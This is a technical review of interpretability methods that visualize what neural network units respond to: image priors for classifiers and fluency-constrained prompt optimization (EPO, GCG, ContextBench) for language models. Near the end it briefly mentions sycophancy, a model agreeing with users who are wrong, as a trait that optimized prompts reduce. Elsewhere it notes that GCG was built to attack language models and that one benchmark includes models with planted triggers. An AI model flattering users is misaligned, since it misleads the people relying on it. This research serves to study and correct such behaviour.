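In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared pictures that seven methods had produced for the same CaffeNet class scores. With hand-made priors such as a blur or a total variation penalty, the picture for "bell pepper" could contain pieces of pepper scattered across the image. With the strongest prior, an image generator, the pictures had more natural colours and a realistic overall structure. The survey raises the question of whether CaffeNet learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin.

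The scattered pieces are weak evidence for the second answer, because a search that changes pixels one by one can raise the score more easily by adding another patch of skin than by arranging a whole object. A whole pepper from a generator is also weak evidence for the first answer, because the generator has learned from photographs what whole objects look like.

The generator came from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. It turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its developers had trained it to run part of CaffeNet backwards: given the activations at CaffeNet's sixth layer, it had to reproduce the photograph that caused them. A second network, which learned to tell generated pictures from real ones, pushed the output towards realism. To visualize a unit, the search looks for the code $y$ whose picture $G(y)$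 activates it most:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \, [\, s(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,]$$

Even with the generator, good pictures still depended partly on hand-made constraints. Besides the small penalty on the size of the code, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues clipped each number in the code to a range based on its values for real images. The clipping improved the pictures substantially.

They also tried generators that run CaffeNet backwards from other layers, keeping the network under study the same. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers typically gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from later layers gave much more coherent pictures. They explain that each number in a convolutional code describes one small region, so the search has to tune every region without information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. A code from a later layer describes the whole image.

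In this clean version of the experiment, the class scores were the same and the generators had learned from the same photographs, but searching a different space of codes changed the result from fragments to whole objects. This is a reason not to read much into either kind of picture.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that CaffeNet captures a lot of global structure. They supported this with the reverse experiment, keeping the generator and changing the network. They trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train CaffeNet and most of the other classifiers discussed here, and the other half contained altered photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and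 blurred the images for the third. The pictures generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details.

So the generator doesn't force every unit's picture to be whole and sharp, but this doesn't settle whether CaffeNet's pepper score depends on how the parts are arranged. The first of these networks was trained to tell ordinary photographs from cut-up ones, which rewarded sensitivity to arrangement, and CaffeNet was not. If CaffeNet's pepper score didn't depend on arrangement, the generator would probably still draw a whole pepper, just as the natural-image prior in the linear example drew a branch for a unit with no weight on branches. A more direct test would be to cut the pepper that the generator drew for CaffeNet into quarters, shuffle them, and measure how far the score falls.

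For hidden neurons, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their generator with an earlier method that used total variation and started from an average of real images. The two methods often agreed on what a neuron detects, except for human and animal faces, which the generator draws badly. Their agreement is better evidence than either picture alone because the priors are so different. The pictures also got worse as the network being studied became less like CaffeNet, and were worse for ResNet than for GoogLeNet. A poor picture may therefore simply mean that the prior and the network are a bad match.

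### Fixing the frequencies

Hand-made priors worked less well as classifiers grew. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues fails on modern networks, no matter how many random transformations it uses. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that method produced images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have. Fel and colleagues did not want to use a generator because nobody could then separate its contribution from the classifier's. Their method, MACO, constrains only one property of the image.

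Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into these waves, then $\mathcal{F}(x) = r e^{i\varphi}$, with magnitudes $r$ and phases $\varphi$. MACO works as follows:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over the ImageNet photographs. This gives a fixed $r$ for all units.
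2. Choose some phases $\varphi$ and combine them with $r$ to get an image, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random part of the image (about a quarter of it on average), enlarge it, and compute the unit's activation.
4. Change the phases, and only the phases, in the direction that increases the activation. Repeat for 256 steps.

This leaves room for recognizable pictures because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

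Fixing the magnitudes also makes one part of the attribution problem easy. The magnitudes are the same for every unit, whether it responds to woven cloth or clear sky, so the overall balance of coarse and fine detail in a MACO picture contains no information about the unit. The search determines where the edges and shapes go, and an average of magnitudes contains no beaks or wheels, so a beak in a MACO picture is better evidence about the network than a beak from a generator. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative about a network, including its reliance on misleading cues.

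The MACO paper compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 class scores from each of three networks. Its plausibility score measures how far a picture lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO scored 1,473 and the older method 1,815. MACO also did better on FID (231 against 250), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones in the features of a standard classifier. The paper also tested whether six other classifiers recognized the intended class in the pictures. For pictures made from ResNetV2, they did so in 82 to 97 percent of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64 percent of the older method's.

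The MACO paper left generators out of the comparison because a learned prior automatically makes pictures resemble real images, which improves the scores. The same objection applies, less strongly, to MACO, because its magnitudes come from ImageNet and the first two scores measure closeness to ImageNet. The test with other classifiers is more convincing, although networks trained on the same photographs may share the same misleading cues.

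A further test on FlexiViT removed parts of MACO one after another. Without the random crops and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real images on both measures. The more natural pictures had lower class scores here, so a comparison of two priors can easily end up comparing a strongly activating picture with a weakly activating one. In a study with 174 people, participants who saw MACO's pictures predicted the networks' responses better than those who saw the older pictures. Those who saw the older pictures did not do significantly better than those who saw none.

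### Copying the statistics of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer optimize an image to match the network's responses to real images, rather than to maximize an activation. They choose about 50 reference images. For a class score, these are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most. They run the references through the network and record how strongly each channel responds at every position. For each channel, they sort the responses from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists over the references. Then they adjust a new image until its sorted responses match these averages.

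Sorting discards positions, so the new image needs the right amount of each feature but can have a different layout. A picture with the same eye repeated forty times would have too many strong responses in some channels, so the method would correct it.

When VITAL visualizes a class score, it doesn't use the score itself. It uses the class only to choose the photographs, which it describes using the network's channels. The result is therefore closer to a summary of the photographs as the network represents them than to a picture of what raises the score. For a hidden neuron, VITAL also traces the neuron's activation back through the network to estimate how relevant each earlier response was, and weights the matching toward the relevant ones.

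Görgün and colleagues also tried this weighting on class scores. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the unweighted picture included parts such as the stem, while the weighted one concentrated on the cap. Both pictures used the same network, class and photographs. The stem appeared because the photographs contain stems, although it contributed little to the classification according to the relevance estimate. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between being easy for people to understand and being faithful to the model's reasoning, and they leave the weighting off for class scores by default.

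Another of their experiments shows how much the references alone can change a picture. They added images from outside the class to the reference set, then measured the FID of the resulting pictures and how often two networks recognized the intended class in them. The networks were ResNet50, the one under study, and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text.

| Outside images added | Recognized by ResNet50 | FID (lower is closer to real images) | Recognized by CLIP |
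|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 73 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113 | 47.3% |

The pictures got steadily worse, though ResNet50 still classified nearly all of them correctly. Görgün and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, and VITAL with 20 outside images does still beat the older methods on CLIP recognition. But the references changed the images enough to make CLIP misclassify some of them, so near-perfect recognition by the network under study isn't enough to verify a picture's content.

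With clean references, *VITAL* reports large gains over MACO. ResNet50 recognized 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures and 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP recognized 66.6 percent of VITAL's and 12.9 percent of MACO's, compared with 69.1 percent of real photographs. MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the tests by Fel and colleagues, in which even unrelated classifiers recognized most of its pictures. The networks and settings differ, but the discrepancy suggests that how a baseline is run can matter as much as the choice of prior.

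VITAL's pictures also activated 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50 slightly more, on average, than the 50 most activating photographs did, while MACO's pictures activated them less.

In a user study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures as better matches to class names and described them in words closer to the correct class. They also rated VITAL higher for hidden neurons, but there they were judging how well a picture reflected photographs that strongly activate the neuron. VITAL imitates such photographs, so it had an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. In a second study, 42 people did a multiple-choice task like the one in the MACO study. For hidden neurons, they chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL and 89 percent with MACO.

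### Comparing pictures that activate the unit equally

One latent of the vision network DINOv3 shows why comparisons should hold activation constant. Zhou and colleagues generated images for it at increasing activation levels, using the same network and prior throughout. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. If one method had produced the court and another the ball, a reader might well have attributed the difference to the priors.

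Zhou and colleagues therefore matched the activations when they compared methods on DINOv3. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one of its layers and randomly chose 100 features from those with high activation. Their own method, EnergyDPS, is the guided diffusion sampler from the previous section, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, the method that searches over prompt vectors. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. The average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which is close enough for most purposes.

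Four people and two AI models then rated the results without being told which method had produced them. For each feature and method, they saw four images, described what the images had in common, and scored from 1 to 4 how clear the shared concept was.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
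| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues give the human averages as 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The averages of the individual scores in the table are slightly different (2.88, 1.79 and 2.02). Every rater put EnergyDPS first, but the size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on the third rater, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. The other three raters' scores average 2.65 for EnergyDPS and 2.35 for MACO.

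EnergyDPS scored higher at matched activations, so the study supports the claim that a better prior can make pictures clearer without lowering activation. It doesn't establish that the clearer concept is the right one. Raters scored whether four images share something visible, and a diffusion model that tends to put grass under every cow would score well even if the feature doesn't respond to grass. Raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods, but they could agree because they all describe the grass that the diffusion model added.

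Zhou and colleagues also swapped the diffusion model for one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. This is a good way to separate the unit from the prior, because a model of faces then has to render features for things like candles or wire mesh. Unfortunately, they scored the results only with two automatic measures of image quality. One fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the other hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation, which seems right. It would be more useful to test whether people name the same concept under both priors, which image quality scores don't measure.

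### Priors made of words

DiffExplainer's pictures often showed different subjects from the other methods' pictures and the best photographs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its search space, which contains only what a prompt can specify. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search further, to actual words. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The gradient of the score then passes back through all three models to a set of adjustable numbers that influence which words the language model picks.

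Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare pictures from both methods with heatmaps of where a classifier's features respond in real photographs. People more often saw a match in meaning or context with DEXTER, and in shape, texture or colour with DiffExplainer. Both methods used a diffusion generator to explain the same features, so this difference came from the kind of prompt. That makes sense because most textures have no name, while objects and scenes are easy to describe in words.

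In another test, they kept Stable Diffusion fixed and changed only how they wrote the prompt, generating 100 images for each of 30 classes. In 15 classes, the annotated features belong to the object itself. The bare class name activated the classifier's target class in 86 images on average, and DEXTER's prompt did so in 88. In the other 15, the annotated features are incidental, such as the usual background, and the averages were 43 images for the class name and 63 for DEXTER's prompt. The numbers varied widely between classes. Both conditions used the same generator, so the extra 20 images must come from words that the search found using the classifier.

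Carnemolla and colleagues also checked for bias inherited from the language model and the generator by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The search still recovered features of the right class, which shows that it can overcome a misleading starting word. The test provides little evidence about what Stable Diffusion adds unprompted, such as the jungle it might draw behind any tiger.

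Unlike classes, hidden features often have no names. When Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, tested by a competitor, but it illustrates how matching activation protects readers from being misled by a prompt-based picture, which can look plausible and have almost nothing to do with the unit.

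Matching activation is not enough, however. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to EnergyDPS: the image should also match a long text prompt describing a great white shark under water, as judged by CLIP. With a match score $f_c(x)$ and a weight $\eta$, the target distribution becomes

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp[\,\eta f_c(x)\,]\, \exp[\,\beta s(x)\,]$$

Across four images, the match score rose from 4 to 41 and the subject changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Replacing the text with a reference image and rewarding pixel-by-pixel similarity to it had the same effect.

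They present this as a warning against mixing an outside goal into the study of a feature. The formula supports a broader reading, because its first two factors together form another prior, one that favours sharks. The experiment therefore changed only the prior, and much of the picture changed while the activation stayed nearly constant. Adding such a goal deliberately can also be useful. If a feature responds equally strongly to a shark picture and to a picture of something else, whatever the two have in common is a good candidate for what it detects.

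### Networks that need less of a prior

Some classifiers give fairly natural pictures even under weak priors. Their developers used adversarial training: at each step an algorithm alters the training images slightly so as to cause mistakes, and the network learns to classify them correctly anyway. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, altering every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can change the score by as much as

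$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An ordinary network can have small weights of alternating sign on thousands of pixels, so faint speckle can add up to a large change in the score. Adversarial training penalizes this sensitivity, so adding speckle during gradient ascent raises the score less. Fel and colleagues note that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in adversarially trained networks, citing work that includes *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* by Engstrom and colleagues (2019).

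If the weak prior stays the same and only the network changes, any change in the picture must come from the network. The speckle in pictures of ordinary classifiers therefore comes partly from the classifiers, and a strong prior hides it. Adversarial training moves the constraint from the search into the network, as the title of the 2019 paper suggests. This helps someone who wants to understand an adversarially trained network but not an ordinary one, because retraining an ordinary network to get cleaner pictures produces a different network.

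### What survives a change of prior

In the linear example from the previous section, birds and branches had a correlation of 0.8, and a unit that ignores branches gave a picture proportional to (1, 0.8). Under a prior with a correlation of 0.2, the picture would be proportional to (1, 0.2). The bird remains and most of the branch disappears, so a researcher who sees both pictures can tell that the branch depends on the prior. But if both priors have a correlation of 0.8, the branch remains too, and the unit seems to respond to branches just as it does to birds.

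The second case is a serious worry for the experiments above because many of the priors share a source. ImageNet supplied the training images for the 2016 generator and for the main diffusion model of Zhou and colleagues, the magnitudes for MACO, and the reference images for VITAL. MACO takes so little from ImageNet that the overlap hardly matters, but the other three can reproduce whatever tends to occur together in those photographs, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. Stable Diffusion and the face model were trained on other images, so they are more useful comparisons.

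Keeping the prior fixed and changing the unit can reveal a bias shared across the images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski amplified one channel of Stable Diffusion to make a candidate starting image for their search, and the result contained a house-like shape. The same shape appeared when they amplified unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it had nothing to do with the channel.

A unit may still respond to content that disappears under a new prior. The new prior may be unable to show that content, as with the 2016 generator and faces. The unit may also respond to several things, and each prior can then show a different one. In *VITAL*, a single MACO picture that mixes burrito and dog strongly activates one channel of ResNet50, and separate sets of reference images give a separate picture of each. Sometimes the weaker prior leaves the search stuck. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got a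 muddy, crowd-like texture for one SAE latent with mild random transformations. Stronger ones gave clear cables, which also appeared in the latent's dataset examples.

When different priors produce conflicting images, or suspiciously similar ones, a researcher can edit an image and measure how the network responds. Nguyen and colleagues used the 2016 generator to search for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees but no birds. The generator can produce birds, so their absence suggested that the captioning network was relying on the branch. When they used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird.

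## Language experiments that change the fluency constraint

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a language model by keeping the unit fixed, changing how fluent the prompt has to be, and checking which words remain. They first needed a search method that works on text, and the early methods worked only partly.

### Searching between words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, studied Imaginet, a small network trained on about 566,000 photo captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the photograph. Gradient ascent on the network's word vectors produced vectors far from any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one (1 would mean the same direction). Replacing each vector with that of the nearest word gave weaker activations than searching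 the captions.

What worked was to start with a blend of the whole vocabulary at each position and slowly force it towards a single word. The weight of word $v$ in the blend is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_v + g_v}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\pi_v$ is a probability that gradient ascent adjusts, $g_v$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. At a high temperature many words share the weight, and near zero one word takes almost all of it.

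This search had no fluency constraint, and its five-word prompts activated the neurons more than the best five-word sequences from the captions. For one neuron in the visual half, the best caption text was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64. This prompt lacks "a" and "and", and Poerner and colleagues conclude that the visual half does not respond to such words. In the language half, a neuron that scores the word "umbrella" produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an". The search did not reward grammar, so the presence of "under an" is good evidence that the neuron's activation depends on it. Another neuron seemed to respond to horse racing, judging from the captions, but its optimized prompt also included motorcycles.

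Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same technique on BERT, a much larger language model from Google, with unpredictable results. They started each search from one of the ten best sentences in a corpus, but the search often ended with a lower activation than it began with. In one failed run, "hands" was the best word for its position, but the blend gave it little weight. As the temperature fell, the search dropped "hands" and ended with three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the words closest to it in BERT's vector space, so moving gradually towards "for" did little to help the search.

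Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. Across 924 BERT neurons, the optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3. They argue that explanations based on words are unfaithful because words activate neurons to only about 3 percent of their potential.

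That conclusion depends on which inputs count. Someone could give a speckled image to a classifier, but nobody can type a vector that lies between word embeddings. Restricting the search to real tokens excludes nothing that a user could send, so it doesn't make the result less faithful if the question is how the network behaves on text.

In both BERT studies, the search came closer to real words when its target was more detailed. Bäuerle and Wexler could reconstruct much of a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one. Baeumel and colleagues got vectors close to words when they optimized 250 to 450 neurons together. The activation of a single neuron leaves most of the prompt undetermined, so the rest has to come from either noise or a prior.

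### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues avoided blends altogether. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), swaps whole tokens to maximize $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, with cross-entropy as the penalty. The best $\lambda$ varies a lot between units, so EPO searches with several values at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens and eight values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 10.
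2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how the objective would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced the one at each position.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens per position, and make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping in one of them at a random position.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants. For each $\lambda$, keep the variant with the best objective, whichever prompt it came from.
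5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one and rebuild the population from it, because the search tends to get stuck.

With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to attack language models. Cardoso and colleagues found that the GCG swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking from step 2, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top of the ranking.

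EPO returns a frontier, meaning the prompts for which the search found no alternative that is both more fluent and more activating. Along it, $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate. The search prefers a less fluent prompt $b$ to a more fluent prompt $a$ when

$$\lambda < \frac{s(b) - s(a)}{R(b) - R(a)}$$

### One frontier, line by line

In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict "dog". The target was the score of "dog" minus the score of the likeliest alternative. They rejected any prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeats the word. A score difference of $d$ means that "dog" is $e^d$ times as probable as the best alternative, which gives the last column of this table:

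| Prompt | Perplexity | Score difference | Probability of "dog" relative to the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 91 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 94 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 208 | 3.24 | 26 |
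| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 341 | 3.59 | 36 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 |

Changing "a" to "your", the only difference between the first two prompts, makes "dog" about thirteen times as probable relative to its most probable alternative, presumably because the animals people call "yours" are mostly pets. Replacing "startle" with "rile" adds little.

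The fourth prompt has none of this wording. All seven prompts still share two properties: a word for an animal at the start ("animaux" is French for "animals") and a last word that a noun could follow. These are the best candidates for what raises the score. "Canine" is also a near-synonym of "dog" that the ban on "dog" doesn't cover.

From the fourth prompt to the last, perplexity rises ninetyfold, but the relative probability of "dog" rises only fourfold. "Not running" stays in three of these prompts and then disappears while the score still rises slightly, so it was not needed. The seemingly stray ">" before "The" stays to the end even as fluency collapses, so it is probably not there to make the prompt fluent.

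The exchange rate shows how sensitive the picture is to the penalty. Taking logarithms of the perplexities, the third prompt has a cross-entropy of 4.543 and the fourth 5.336, so the fourth wins when

$$\lambda < \frac{3.24 - 1.13}{5.336 - 4.543} \approx 2.7$$

Of these seven prompts, a researcher would see the one about riling with $\lambda = 3$ and a prompt about a canine that is not running with $\lambda = 2$. However, Thompson and colleagues ran the search twice for each target word, so the two groups of prompts may come from different runs. If so, the random starting prompts could partly explain the change of subject.

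### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues repeated the search sixty times for one neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, starting each run from a different random prompt. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 (a perplexity of about 148), the highest activation in each run ranged from 0 to 8.6.

Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." or "eg". Below 5, many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron. A single search that got stuck at an activation of 2.4 could therefore have missed the neuron's response to these phrases, whatever the fluency penalty. Two runs under the same prior can differ more than runs under different priors, and most published frontiers come from one or two runs.

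The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". Some of the strongest prompts combined several phrases that mean the same thing, as in "ie for example". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and activates more when more of them are present. People rarely write two such phrases in a row, and a search through the dataset had not found the combination. Although some of these prompts were gibberish, one that ends "(ie example, if" had a cross-entropy of 3.81, close to the average for real text, and an activation of 6.71.

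At a cross-entropy of about 4, the sixty optimization runs reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than did the 64 most activating excerpts from 500 million tokens of the Pile. So for this neuron, the advantage of optimization did not depend on unnatural text.

Thompson and colleagues got a different result for random directions in activation space. They picked 50 at each of seven layers and compared how well EPO and a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile could find prompts that align the model's activations with them. They used 1,024 random prompts to put the results on a common scale. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. When they kept only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text, the examples from the Pile did slightly better, though the distributions were similar.

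On random directions, optimization's lead came from text that people would not normally write. The two results do not fairly compare neurons with random directions, because the "example" neuron's result came from sixty runs and the dataset search was five times as large. The difference may still be real, since a trained neuron can respond to several related phrases that a prompt can combine, and there is no reason to expect this of a random direction.

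A higher activation does not always make it clearer what a neuron responds to, either. For a neuron in the third layer, optimization again found prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example. The prompts contained component words such as "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common.

### ContextBench

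In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on a much larger scale. Their benchmark contains 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a set of short stories, and some models with planted triggers. They chose latents that vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether the activation falls on one token or a whole passage.

They also built two variants of EPO that add a stronger prior from another language model. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write natural-sounding variations of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, plus a random selection of the others, and has the language model LLaDA rewrite the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote prompts from each latent's dataset examples and its description on Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated descriptions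 of SAE latents.

The table shows how often each method reached a higher activation than the dataset examples and than plain EPO, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The appendix suggests that these rates cover only the 102 Gemma latents, not all 205.

| Method | Beats dataset examples | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| EPO | 95.1% | – |
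| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 60.0% |

The gap between EPO and the dataset examples is large. The variants' lead over EPO is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 to 70 percent for EPO-Inpainting. Still, rewriting most of a prompt with another language model did not lower the activation on most latents. Much of the original wording was therefore probably unnecessary.

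The cross-entropy limit of 9 is generous. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the "dog" prompt with `="{{` in the middle, at 6,718, would pass. Graham and colleagues say they based the range on human-written text, but a cross-entropy of 9 would be almost five standard deviations above the mean for twelve-token excerpts from the Pile. This comparison is rough because the models and text lengths differ. A win at this limit doesn't mean that EPO found prompts a person would call fluent.

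Five people rated 80 sentences from the story task for fluency, as a check on whether cross-entropy matches human judgement. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. However, the sentences came from four methods that differed greatly in fluency, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The raters also saw no texts from the latent task, where the wording can be much stranger.

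*ContextBench* also contradicts Cardoso and colleagues on whether EPO outperforms GCG. EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of latents in the benchmark, but when Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations on 486 Gemma latents, GCG beat EPO on 63 percent. One reason is that most GCG prompts in *ContextBench* failed the fluency limit. Another is that Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one prompt at a time, while Cardoso and colleagues gave it six independent prompts and kept the best. EPO's population tends to converge on minor variations of one prompt, so six independent GCG searches are harder for it to beat.

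Newer work makes the advantage over dataset examples look less general. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a method that generates texts for a given direction. In a test on 512 latents from a larger SAE, the best of eight generated texts activated the latent in 89 percent of cases, but exceeded the latent's highest activation in a 10-million-token corpus in only 31 percent.

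### Descriptions that were wrong

Optimized prompts can expose errors in descriptions based on dataset examples. In *ContextBench*, one latent's examples suggested that it responds to present-day celebrities, but EPO's prompts produced stronger activations by mentioning famous people from the past. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description did not reflect this. GPT-4o followed the description, and its prompts activated the latent much less than EPO's did.

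*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case. Neuronpedia described a latent as concerning instructions for web development, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated the latent more strongly than any text on Neuronpedia.

In these cases the dataset was the misleading prior. Recent celebrities are common in web text, just as branches are common in photographs of birds. Optimization helped because it could produce texts outside the dataset and because the researchers measured the activation of those texts. The measurement matters more, because the GPT-4o prompts were perfectly fluent and only the activation showed that they were about the wrong thing.

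### Whether fluency helps the reader

Cardoso and colleagues tested the fluency constraint on its own by adding it to GCG as a penalty at four strengths, from 0.3 to 9. They used 50 latents, chosen to include many difficult ones. Stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set, although one hope had been that the penalty would guide the search away from dead ends.

To test whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). GCG with a fluency penalty of 1 scored about the same as GCG without one. Activation mattered much more. For plain GCG, it correlated with the rating at 0.645, and the great majority of prompts that activated their latent more strongly than the best dataset example were interpretable, even though they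 were gibberish.

This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it favours dropping the constraint, but it has two weaknesses. First, the raters saw an explanation of the latent and its dataset examples before they scored the prompts, and recognizing a known pattern in gibberish is easier than discovering an unknown one. Second, the difficult latents came from the last three layers, where activations are typically much larger, so a penalty of 1 may have been too weak to change much. Thompson and colleagues warn that targets on different scales need different settings.

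A fluent starting prompt seems to help the search in a way that a constant fluency penalty does not. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability, and applies a fluency penalty mainly late in the search. It reached higher activations than GCG on 70 percent of the 486 latents, and raters found its prompts significantly more interpretable. In a separate test with GCG, a fluent starting prompt led to a higher best activation than a random one in 62 percent of cases.

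But a starting point can leave its own content in the result. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that reduce traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Random starts mostly gave fragments in several languages. Starting from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully", the search arrived at "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the error rate fell from 71 to 52 percent. The phrase about correcting misconceptions was already in the starting prompt, so something about the new arrangement must account for the drop. A reader who saw only the result would probably credit the phrase instead.

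The most readable prompt is also not necessarily the most informative. One of the prompts that Saini and colleagues found against sycophancy in Llama 3.1 begins "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher", which is decent English but has no apparent connection to sycophancy.

### How a fluency constraint differs from an image prior

An image prior can act on details too small to change what the image shows. A slight blur removes speckle but leaves a dog snout intact, because the image contains about 150,000 numbers and the snout doesn't depend on any particular one. In a twelve-token prompt, by contrast, every token affects both the fluency and the meaning, so a word that the search adds to make the sentence flow takes the place of one that could have raised the activation.

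Small edits can change what a prompt is about. In the story task of *ContextBench*, a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a different word likely at the end. In one story, economists find a healthcare plan "rash" or "sound", and the goal was to make "rash" more likely. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable". In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in 8, and EPO-Assist did so in 2.

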